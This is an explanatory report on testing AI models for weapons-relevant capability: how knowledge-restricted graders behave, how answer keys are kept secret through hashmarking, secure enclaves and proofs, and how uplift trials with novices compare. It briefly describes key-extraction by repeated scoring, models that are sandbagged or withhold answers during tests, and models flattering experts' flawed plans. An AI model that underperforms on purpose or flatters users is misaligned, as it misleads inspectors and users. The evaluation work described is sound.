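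An inspector can check a grader without knowing the subject. Lin mixed a sheet of the official answers and a blank sheet in with the answers to be marked, and the graders gave the official answers an average of 99% and the blank sheet zero every time. The inspector should reject a grader that fails this check, but passing doesn't show how the grader treats a correct answer written in a different form from the official one.

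### When the grader disagrees with the key

More knowledge can make a grader less faithful to the answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to ordinary factual questions with wrong ones and asked AI graders to mark against them. The graders should then have passed answers that matched the wrong reference and failed those that did not.

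GPT-4o marked 98.5% of the answers to one set of science questions as instructed when it had the original references, but only 49.8% when it had random replacements. The graders' most common error was to reject an answer that matched the reference. Larger models didn't reliably do better, but GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The problem nearly disappeared when the grader already believed the replacement, which suggests that the graders understood the instructions but relied on their own knowledge instead.

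A grader that knows the subject may correct a faulty answer key, but it may also reject a correct answer because its own knowledge is wrong or out of date. An inspector who sees only the mark can't tell which happened. The grader should therefore report any disagreement with the key separately, so that an expert can settle it.

A grading model with no knowledge of the subject has nothing that could conflict with the key, so it might follow the key more faithfully, even where the key is wrong. Lee and colleagues didn't test such a model, but their results are a reason to expect this.

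### A grader without the hazardous knowledge

Developers can make a knowledge-restricted inspector by unlearning, which alters a finished model, or by filtering, which keeps the subject out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered in two stages. They searched each document for terms taken from 24,453 biology papers. If a document contained two or more of these terms, they used a small classifier to check whether it was about the unwanted subject. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the search found, about 8% of the main training data.

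The filtered models were also hard to retrain. After 10,000 steps of further training on roughly 300 million tokens from the biology papers, they still scored below the ordinary model. This resistance to retraining makes filtering attractive for an inspector whose weights might be stolen or misused, although the researchers point out that a determined attacker could train for longer.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model could still use hazardous information that someone gave it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The models took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt. Both the filtered models and the ordinary model did well on the open-book version, so the filtered models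 could use what they read about a subject they had not learned.

A filtered model that can find an answer in an abstract can probably also recognise when a short answer matches a key, so it can work as a grader. The same ability to use supplied text is a weakness if the aim is to prevent misuse, because an attacker can give the model a document or connect it to a search engine.

The method of restriction matters here. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, which disrupts the processing of hazardous text, the models had trouble with the questions even when the answer was in front of them. A grader like that would be safer to leave running but much less use with a key, because it couldn't process the key properly either. (Combining further training with the open-book prompt defeated every defence that the researchers tried, so circuit breaking wouldn't hold against someone who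 could retrain the grader.)

A filtered grader becomes less restricted once it receives the key, because its prompt then contains the reference answer and the tested model's answer, which together may be more specific than anything the filter removed. Someone who could question the grader at that point might get it to repeat both. The inspector can delete the prompt afterwards, and the weights will not have changed. The inspector can also limit the grader's output to a mark, or use a small classifier like the one in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, which outputs a verdict and can't write text. Either measure prevents the grader from quoting the key, but also removes the explanation an expert would need to review a doubtful mark.

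Filtering therefore protects against what a grader might reveal without the key. Once the grader has the key, its safety depends on who can access it and what it can output, as with any other model.

The open-book results are also weaker evidence that filtered models can grade than they might seem. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small by current standards and were not trained to follow instructions. The questions were multiple-choice, so cues in the options may have helped. Picking out a fact from an abstract is also easier than recognising that two differently worded accounts of a failed experiment describe the same mistake. Matching such accounts takes familiarity with the field's vocabulary, and a filter that drops every document containing two suspect terms probably removes some harmless uses of that vocabulary too.

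### Correct answers that the key leaves out

A grader needs more than the key to mark the question about the badly mixed beer, in which the sugar syrup sank to the bottom of the bucket. To get full marks, a model has to recommend running the beer onto the syrup or stirring it gently next time.

Suppose a model instead recommends putting a measured sugar tablet into each bottle, a common method that avoids the mixing problem. An experienced brewer would accept the answer and add it to the rubric, but a grader with no knowledge of brewing can only tell that it doesn't match the rubric. The grader also can't accept every unfamiliar answer. Shaking the bucket hard isn't in the rubric either, and although it would mix in the syrup, it would also mix in air, which spoils beer.

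The same problem arises in grading mathematical proofs, since a theorem can have several. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, instructs its AI graders to match the steps of a different but valid method to equivalent points in the marking scheme. The instructions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) also describe the reference as "not necessarily the only valid solution". *RefGrader* (2025) is stricter and gives no credit for an incomplete alternative step, even if its central idea is right.

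All of these rules require the grader to decide whether an unfamiliar method is valid. In mathematics, the grader can at least try to check the logic line by line. But whether a substitute step works in a laboratory depends on facts about materials and organisms, which the builders of a knowledge-restricted inspector deliberately removed.

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 200 troubleshooting tasks and gets 140 right, or 70%. It solves 35 of those 140 by a route that isn't in the answer key. A grader that can only match answers to the key marks those 35 wrong and gives the model 105, or 52.5%. If the threshold for concern were 60%, the model would appear to be safely below it.

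The error can also reverse the ranking of two models. A weaker model that solves 60% of the tasks, always by a route in the key, would score 60% and rank above the stronger one. More capable models may well find more routes that the question writers didn't think of, in which case the test would underestimate them most.

If a grader passes a share $s$ of the correct answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, a model whose true success rate is $p$ will have a recorded score of

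$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

and the inspector can recover the true rate from

$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, $s$ is 0.75 and $f$ is zero, so the formula turns 52.5% back into 70%. If the grader also passed 10% of the wrong answers, the recorded score would be 55.5%, because the wrongly passed answers would partly offset the wrongly failed ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both error rates in its estimates instead of assuming the grader's marks are correct.

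The correction depends on an accurate figure for $s$. Testing the grader on the official answers, as Lin did, gives a figure that is too high, because the grader will pass nearly all of them. The estimate of $s$ will be close to 1, and the formula will leave the 52.5% almost unchanged. The test has to include correct answers that the key leaves out, and only an expert can supply or recognise them.

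That doesn't require an expert to mark everything. In the example, the grader fails 95 answers, of which 35 are correct. If an expert reads a random 30 of those 95 and finds that 11 are correct, the estimated success rate is

$$0.525 + 0.475 \times \frac{11}{30} \approx 0.70$$

with a margin of about 7 points either way. The expert reads 30 answers instead of 200, and the inspector needs only the count. If the grader might also be too generous, the expert should read a sample of the passes as well.

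This works only for hazards that the expert can recognise, which excludes those that no expert has yet described. For recognisable hazards, the expert can add each newly found route to the key before the next test. The key will then miss fewer correct answers, but it will also contain more ways of doing the dangerous thing.

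## Keeping questions and answers secret during the test

An answer key that would help an attacker can't simply be locked away, because someone has to run the model on the test. The evaluator wants to protect the test, and the developer wants to protect the model.

### What leaks and to whom

Evaluators usually send questions to a commercial model through its API, the interface for outside software, so the questions reach the developer's computers in readable form and may stay in its logs. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of research papers which found that 42% may have leaked test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the researchers used a form of access that didn't rule out training on their questions. The papers exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks. A developer can spoil a test unintentionally if it trains on user data without recognising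 the test questions in it.

An evaluator could avoid the logs by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train and that a stolen copy could be misused, so developers have strong reasons to restrict access to the weights, perhaps even among their own staff. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in readable form to keep a test secret.

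The key can also leak through the scores. Bricman described an attacker who submits a set of answers, changes one and submits the set again. If the number of correct answers falls, the old answer was right. On a test of 100 four-option questions, the attacker could start with A for every answer and then change them one at a time. Changing an answer to B lowers the score if A was right and raises it if B was right. If the score stays the same, the answer is C or D, and one more attempt shows which. That averages 1.5 attempts per question, so about 150 scored attempts would reveal the whole key, even to someone who had never read the questions.

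Reporting only pass or fail slows the attacker down, but the results still reveal answers. Once a set of answers is exactly on the pass mark, replacing a correct answer with a wrong one turns the pass into a fail. Limiting the number of attempts works better. A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most $\log_2 101 \approx 6.7$ bits of information, while the key holds 200 bits, two for each question. No strategy can be sure of recovering the key in fewer than about 30 attempts, and a key holder who allows three reveals at most a tenth of the key's information.

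Repeated scoring can mislead an inspector even if the developer learns none of the answers. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published the result of the best one. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the company as Meta. On a hazardous-capability test, a developer would be tempted to report the lowest score instead. If 27 equally capable versions each had a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the lowest score would typically be about 40%. The key holder should therefore count the attempts and give the inspector that number with the score.

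### Hashmarking

Bricman's scheme, hashmarking, lets an auditor publish a test without publishing its answers. It relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. Websites use such functions to check passwords without storing them.

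The scheme has four steps:

1. Each expert writes questions with short answers and hashes every answer together with its question. The auditor receives the questions in readable form and the answers only as hashes.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they can, hash those answers in the same way and return them.
3. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered, and questions on which the experts' hashes don't match.
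4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.

For a question $q$ with correct answer $a$, the published hash is $h = H(q, a)$. To mark a model's answer $a'$, anyone can compute $H(q, a')$ and check whether it equals $h$. If it doesn't, they learn that the answer was wrong but not what the right one is.

Including the question in the hash is called salting. Without it, an attacker could hash a long list of chemical names once and look up every answer in the test. With the question as salt, the attacker has to hash the whole list again for each question.

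An auditor who knows nothing about the subject can do all of this, including the quality control in the third step, but the answers have to match exactly. Suppose a brewing question asks which gauge estimates sugar from how strongly a liquid bends light. If one expert writes "refractometer" and another writes "a refractometer", their hashes will differ and the auditor will discard a good question. The question therefore has to specify the form of the answer, such as one lowercase word. This works for names and numbers, but not for a diagnosis such as "the sugar syrup sank to the bottom of the bucket", which a model could word in hundreds of ways.

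Turning the diagnosis into a multiple-choice question would standardize the answer's wording, but an attacker could then find the answer by hashing all four options. Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash function and suggests settings at which one processor core computes about one hash a minute. Hashing four options would then take about four minutes. For an open question with 10,000 plausible answers, trying them all would take one core about seven days, but 100 rented cores could do it in less than two hours. The answers therefore have to be obscure as well as unambiguous.

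A language model makes the search much faster because it can rank the candidates. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in only 3% of its attempts. It would score badly on the test, but in 100 independent attempts, the chance that it gives the right answer at least once is

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$$

and hashing all 100 answers takes one core at most 100 minutes.

Bricman replied that a model which can do this already has some of the knowledge, and that the scheme only has to make the search less attractive than other ways of getting the information. That may be fair for facts that are easy to look up. But an attacker with 100 candidate answers might otherwise have to test them in a laboratory, and the published hash lets them check each one with a minute of computing. The auditor also can't withdraw the hashes once people have copied them, so the answers have to stay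 hard for future models to guess too.

The questions remain readable, and they can draw attention to a hazard even without answers. Bricman suggested mixing in less sensitive questions, but recognised that this makes the score less informative. If only 10% of the questions concern serious hazards, a model could score 90% while getting all of those wrong, or 10% by getting only those right.

He also considered releasing the test in stages, with the answers to each batch of questions serving as the key that decrypts the next. Readers without the knowledge would then never see the later questions. But a single wrong answer could lock a model out of the remaining batches, so its score might be a poor measure of what it knew about the later material.

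A more basic problem is that hashmarking leaves the developer to grade its own model. A developer could claim its model did badly when it did well, and nobody else would know. Bricman accepted that the scheme is useful only to people who want to know what their own models can do. An inspector who doubts the developer's word needs evidence of what the developer actually ran.

### The double-blind pilot

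In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two evaluations designed to provide that evidence while keeping both the test and the model secret. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model that had been generally available for about a year. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

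Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI to promote independent audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes AVERI's proposed scale of assurance, which runs from today's limited outside testing to evidence strong enough to support a treaty. AVERI took no payment for the pilot, according to MINT Research, although it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and several other developers.

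The test ran in a secure enclave. The processor's manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. It also hashes the software loaded in the enclave and signs the hash, producing a record called an attestation. If the signed hash matches the hash of software that both sides have inspected, they know before sending any data what will happen to it.

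In an AI evaluation, the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for analysing it may both contain trade secrets, so the two sides can't simply let each other read all of it. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. The evaluator can't see how the developer combines these functions, but knows that the hidden code can't copy out the questions.

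One party rents the enclave, which lets it switch the machine off but gives it no other privileges. Both parties check the attestation. If they need to write compatible code, they can exchange dummy versions of the model and the test. Each then uploads its real files and its code, with any secret parts blacked out. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved it, and sends the result to whichever party they chose beforehand.

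AVERI took its prompts from a reserve that no model had processed, part of MLCommons' safety test AILuminate. MLCommons warns that a good result means only that the test found no critical weaknesses, not that the model is safe. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses themselves. Google received a confidential report, and nobody published a score.

The enclave kept the responses from Google, but AVERI's graders still read them. For a more dangerous test, the parties could agree to run an AI grader inside the enclave and release only the marks, so that no person would read the answers. The inspector would then depend entirely on that grader, which would be difficult to check.

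The pilot's prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards and cyberattacks, among other subjects. But AILuminate tests whether a model produces harmful content on request, not whether it could help an expert fix a failed experiment. The pilot therefore showed that two organisations would trust an enclave with real secrets, but it did not test whether they would trust one with the most dangerous kind of answer key.

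### What the pilot cost

Encryption adds little computing overhead. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, citing measurements by NVIDIA, which made the graphics chip. Rajore and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B, a small downloadable model, on 5,153 test items and found that the enclave increased the time per item by about 1%.

Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, though Trask and colleagues give no figures for either. The 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran GPT-2 on five rows of public biology data gives a rough idea of the difference. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the files and computing the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Everyone involved was on the same call and nothing was confidential,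 so the human part would presumably take much longer in an evaluation with real secrets.

Testing larger models will be harder. The 2026 pilot used one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so it would require at least 13 such chips. The messages between those chips create a new risk, because their timing could reveal something about the model's design.

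Secure multi-party computation avoids enclaves altogether. The developer's and evaluator's computers exchange scrambled messages and compute the result together, without either revealing its data. This removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer, but it is far slower. In Rajore and colleagues' test of Llama 2 7B, each item took about 12.3 seconds instead of 0.05, and the two computers exchanged nearly 39 gigabytes per item. These methods also typically require both sides to know the model's architecture, which a developer may want to keep secret.

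### Who still has to be trusted

In the ideal design, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to work together to break the secrecy. An evaluator might reasonably think that unlikely when neither company has any interest in the test. But in this pilot, Google owned both the cloud and the model. Its services also signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators were relying on Google to confirm that it couldn't read their questions.

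The evaluators also couldn't inspect all of the code that ran Gemini or confirm that it used only approved functions, because some of it was proprietary and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much work. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and check that they got the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys they don't have. Google does publish the source code and the expected hashes, and an outside party validated the build process. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this, and AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement.

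The pilot described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) protects well against accidental leaks, which are probably the more common problem, because no prompt reaches an ordinary log. It protects less well against a developer that sets out to deceive the evaluator and controls the service that checks the enclave. The paper's claim that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore a little stronger than the evidence supports.

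Using another company's cloud would remove some of that dependence. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, and the attestation was checked by Microsoft and NVIDIA, which supplied neither the model nor the test. An evaluator testing for weapons knowledge could reasonably insist on the same arrangement, but the developer would then have to send its encrypted weights to a competitor's data centre.

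### Contracts, proofs and partial answers

Most evaluators still rely on the developer to sign a confidentiality agreement and promise not to log the questions. Isaac and colleagues note that such arrangements have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. They need no special hardware, so they work for models of any size, but the evaluator may be unable to detect a breach. An evaluator who holds some questions in reserve can at least check later whether the developer's next model does suspiciously better on the questions already sent than on the reserved ones.

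A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for some of this trust by showing mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. In *P4Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues publish the problems and keep the answers private. Developers submit proofs that their models' answers are correct, and anyone can verify the proofs without learning the answers.

The researchers demonstrated this on two kinds of mathematical problem. In one, the model has to find true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. In the other, the discrete logarithm problem, it has to find an exponent that gives a stated result in modular arithmetic. A computer can easily check a proposed answer to either problem, even when solving it is very hard, but no comparable calculation can check an explanation of why a yeast culture died.

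A developer could in principle prove that it has an answer matching a published hash, which would extend the idea to factual questions. But the slow hash functions that protect a hashmark would probably make such proofs take a great deal of computation.

These proofs can show that an answer is correct, but not that the model found it, since a person or another program might have supplied it. A developer that submits no proof may have a model that failed or may prefer not to reveal that it succeeded, so an inspector trying to establish that a model lacks a capability learns very little. Bricman hoped for a more ambitious proof, covering the whole process of putting particular questions to a particular model and marking its answers. That could show failures as well as successes, but he thought in 2023 that the technology was still at an early stage.

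*CapBencher* addresses leaked or overfitted tests by publishing only part of the answer key. The test builder prepares several correct answers to each question and publishes one of them, chosen at random. For example, a question might ask which of four sugars and starches brewer's yeast can ferment, where glucose and maltose are both correct. The published key lists only one of the two, and even a model with perfect knowledge of the subject can't predict which.

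If every question has two such answers, a model that hasn't seen the key will score at most 50% on average. Even if it could identify both answers to all of 100 questions, it would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of scoring 65 or more, so a score that high would strongly suggest that the key had leaked. However, this method makes the test worse at distinguishing between models. On a four-option test, the gap between guessing and the best expected score without the key shrinks from 75 points to 25, and it takes roughly nine times as many questions to separate two models equally well.

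This method is sensible for a mathematics test but poor for a test about weapons. The published answer is correct, so an attacker can use it even if the builder keeps other information secret. The alarm also detects scores that are too high, while a developer hoping to avoid restrictions would want a low score.

| Arrangement | What it hides | What it proves | What the inspector still takes on trust |
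|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with no-logging terms | The weights from the evaluator, and the questions from the public | Nothing by itself | That the developer keeps its promise and makes no mistakes |
| Hashmarking | The answers, from anyone who can't guess them | Whether an answer matches the experts' | The developer's account of its own score |
| Secure enclave | The questions and responses from the developer, and the weights from the evaluator | Which software ran | The chip manufacturer, whoever verifies the attestation, and any code that nobody could inspect |
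| Zero-knowledge proofs, as in P4Bench | The answers | That the developer has a correct answer | That the model produced it |
| Partly disclosed answers, as in CapBencher | The other correct answers | That a very high score is suspicious | That a low score is genuine |

For a private troubleshooting test, the realistic options today are a contract and an enclave, because the other three either can't handle long answers or can't keep them secret. A contract is probably enough for questions that would merely lose their value if they leaked. For an answer key that could help someone build a weapon, an enclave seems worth the extra weeks or months of legal work and code review.

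### Bad questions and substituted models

Secrecy doesn't improve the questions. Rajore and colleagues want auditors to be able to check the quality of a private benchmark, which is difficult if the auditor can't read it. Some checks used on public tests, such as the options-only check, would work inside an enclave. The key holder and the auditor could agree on the code in advance and release only the percentage of answers that the models guessed correctly. An expert would still need to judge ambiguous questions.

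The key may also be wrong. Matching hashes show that several experts gave the same answer, but experts who learned from the same textbook may share its mistakes. Outsiders can still list the questions where strong models agree on an answer that does not match the hash, but the people best qualified to settle those cases are often the experts who agreed on the key.

Finally, the model in the enclave may not be the model that the public uses. The attestation that Trask and colleagues describe covers the software that the enclave loads, but not the weights, which arrive later as data. A developer could upload an older version, or one that it had trained to do badly. (A model might also withhold answers without being told to.) The enclave could give the inspector a hash of the weights, which would identify the tested version without revealing it. To compare that with the public version, the inspector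 would need a trustworthy hash from the computers that serve the public. Otherwise, the developer could repeat the hash from the test.

The same weights can behave differently once a developer adds new instructions, safety filters or tools such as a search engine. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that evaluators can learn much from results beyond the specific settings they tested. An inspector should therefore ask for a list of the instructions, filters and tools active in the enclave, and treat any later change as a reason to rerun the test.

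## Comparing test scores with what people achieve in practice

The latest models outscore most specialists on written troubleshooting questions, but this matters for weapons risk only if the models would also help someone do the work. Researchers measure that help with uplift trials. They randomly split novices into two groups, give one group a model and the internet and the other only the internet, and count how many people in each group complete the same task. Without random assignment, the most motivated people might choose the model, and their success would be mistaken for uplift.

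Making parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would risk an accident and probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Researchers therefore use harmless tasks that need similar skills. These tasks suit an inspector who isn't an expert, because an instrument can often measure whether a participant succeeded and there is no answer key to guard. The inspector still has to rely on experts to judge whether the harmless task is a fair substitute.

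### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together model the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the trial used an adeno-associated virus because it can't replicate by itself, which makes it safer to study than influenza. But it is also generally simpler to build.

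One group of 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block hazardous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using models, but no laboratory instruction. Participants knew what to produce, but had to find a method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups, so the scientists who measured them didn't know which participants had used a model.

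| Task | What participants had to do | Success with models | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | Measure tiny volumes of dye accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | Keep human cells healthy through three rounds of growth | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | Assemble two DNA molecules from a stock of fragments | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | Make the harmless virus in cells | 18% | 12% |
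| RNA measurement | Measure how much RNA a sample contains | 10% | 7% |
| Core sequence | Complete cell culture, cloning and virus production | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of the core sequence as the main outcome. Four participants with access to models completed it, compared with five without. The available models included OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting. A very high score on that test was therefore compatible with no visible gain in the main outcome.

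### What nine completions can rule out

The risk ratio, which is the success rate of the group with models divided by the other group's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a model cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter, and also with it multiplying that chance by about two and a half. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8% compared with 6.6%.

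Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The internet group had five completions, so the model group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

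The trial is more informative about large effects. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, so the true success rate for similar novices with similar models is unlikely to be above 13%. The researchers had planned for 40% with models and 19% without. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*), and the median predictions were 27% with models and 12% without. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%. People who know the work well may have forgotten how hard it is for beginners, which is also a reason for caution when experts use a test score to judge how much a model would help a beginner.

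After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice with AI models is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without them. The 95% credible interval, which under the model has a 95% probability of containing the true figure, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence.) The estimated probability of any positive effect was 85.5%.

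An analysis devised after the fact deserves less weight than one fixed in advance, although several alternative statistical models gave similar pooled estimates. Results on the smaller steps within the tasks also suggest that the AI models helped modestly. The group with AI models had higher completion rates on 21 of 22 steps, but the steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. The clearest individual gain was in cell culture, where the group with AI models finished about six days sooner on average. "No significant uplift" accurately describes the main result, but an inspector would be wrong to shorten it to "no uplift".

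### Novices at a computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect on work that people can do at a desk. The researchers, mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten had no science background and answered the written questions in six of the sets, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program. They worked on the longer design and coding problems, usually one each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems.

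Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. An accuracy of 5% means odds of about 0.053, and multiplying this by 4.16 gives

$$\frac{0.053 \times 4.16}{1 + 0.053 \times 4.16} \approx 0.18$$

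This fits the reported rise from about 5% to over 17%. The effect is still large, since the novices gave roughly three and a half times as many right answers.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models, above the experts' 22.2%. Novices with models also scored higher than the experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (41.3% to 31.0%), but lower on the general molecular biology test (25.3% to 32.5%). The experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question, so the novices may have had more time. But extra time alone can't explain the novices' scores, because the same people did so badly without a model. The bigger weakness is the sample of only ten novices, some of whom may have had practice in writing prompts.

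The only set without uplift was a long virology design problem, on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. This suggests part of the uplift elsewhere came from help finding the right source, although the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. The best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the assisted novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, it scored 60.5% and they scored 42.2%. Many participants would have done better to give the model the question and copy its answer. Assisted novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%. But a few of them had found full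 questions from that exam online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

### Why the results differ

The age of the models can't explain the difference, because both studies used much the same models from mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests, based on the two studies together, that uplift may be greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is the obvious explanation, since people can't learn to handle cells just by reading a chatbot's instructions. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

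The pattern within the trial doesn't quite fit this, however. Models seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. They didn't help more participants complete the cloning task, which began with choosing the right DNA fragments and chemicals. That choice can be made at a desk, but the models often recommended the wrong ones. In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, novices with models scored 77.8% on a DNA-fragment design problem, compared with 16.7% for novices without them. The novices in that study could program, which may have helped them use or check the models' answers.

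The two studies also count success differently. A test gives credit for each right answer, while a laboratory procedure fails if any essential step fails. Suppose a procedure has ten essential steps, and a novice using a model gets each right 70% of the time. If the novice can't repeat a failed step, the chance of finishing is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. Participants in the laboratory study could try again as often as they liked, but a failed attempt could use up several of their sessions.

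Test questions also contain information that a novice might not think to give. The question about the badly mixed beer includes the details that the brewer poured the syrup gently and filled the bottles in order. An experienced brewer put them in because they point to the answer. A beginner would be more likely to ask only why some bottles gush, and the model would have to guess the cause or know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues similarly point out that experts write benchmarks in technical language, but others read them as predictions of how useful a model will be to novices.

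Novices also have trouble recognising bad advice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when it is misleading them. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models often gave quick, plausible answers that were wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models were right only about 45% of the time even when they said they were 100% confident.

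Participants in the laboratory trial who used the models heavily were also no more likely to succeed at cell culture than those who used them little, and 40% of the group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. These participants may have been poor at using the models, in which case the trial understates what a practised user could achieve. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring works when the model is usually right, but on the cloning task it would have led people to order the wrong materials.

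### Newer models and later trials

Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and today's models are much stronger still. Torres told Hindustan Times in May 2026 that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences. If those errors stopped people at the cloning stage, repeating the trial could give a very different result. Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a small OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot that assembled DNA.

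Better models can still give bad advice. Anthropic found that its recent models helped PhD-level biologists plan complex virology experiments better and much faster than colleagues who had only the internet. But every plan contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. When experts proposed something unworkable, the models often encouraged them and elaborated on the idea.

Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026, but its results don't appear to be public yet. After learning the first result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted a median of 7% success with models if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts deserve only modest confidence, because the same people greatly overestimated the first result and benchmark scores have often risen faster than forecasters expected.

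The largest study from the second half of 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested planning. Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without help from an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model, and nobody carried out any part of them. The researchers found "material uplift" only for radiological weapons, and reported that it fell below their threshold after they added safeguards.

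Experts also rated the model's instructions separately, and these ratings are especially useful for judging test scores. They rated the instruction behind 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones as good as an expert's or better. An inspector who saw only those percentages would expect the model to help about equally in both fields, but the researchers found material uplift in only one. The figure for biology was 19%, and the researchers found no material uplift there.

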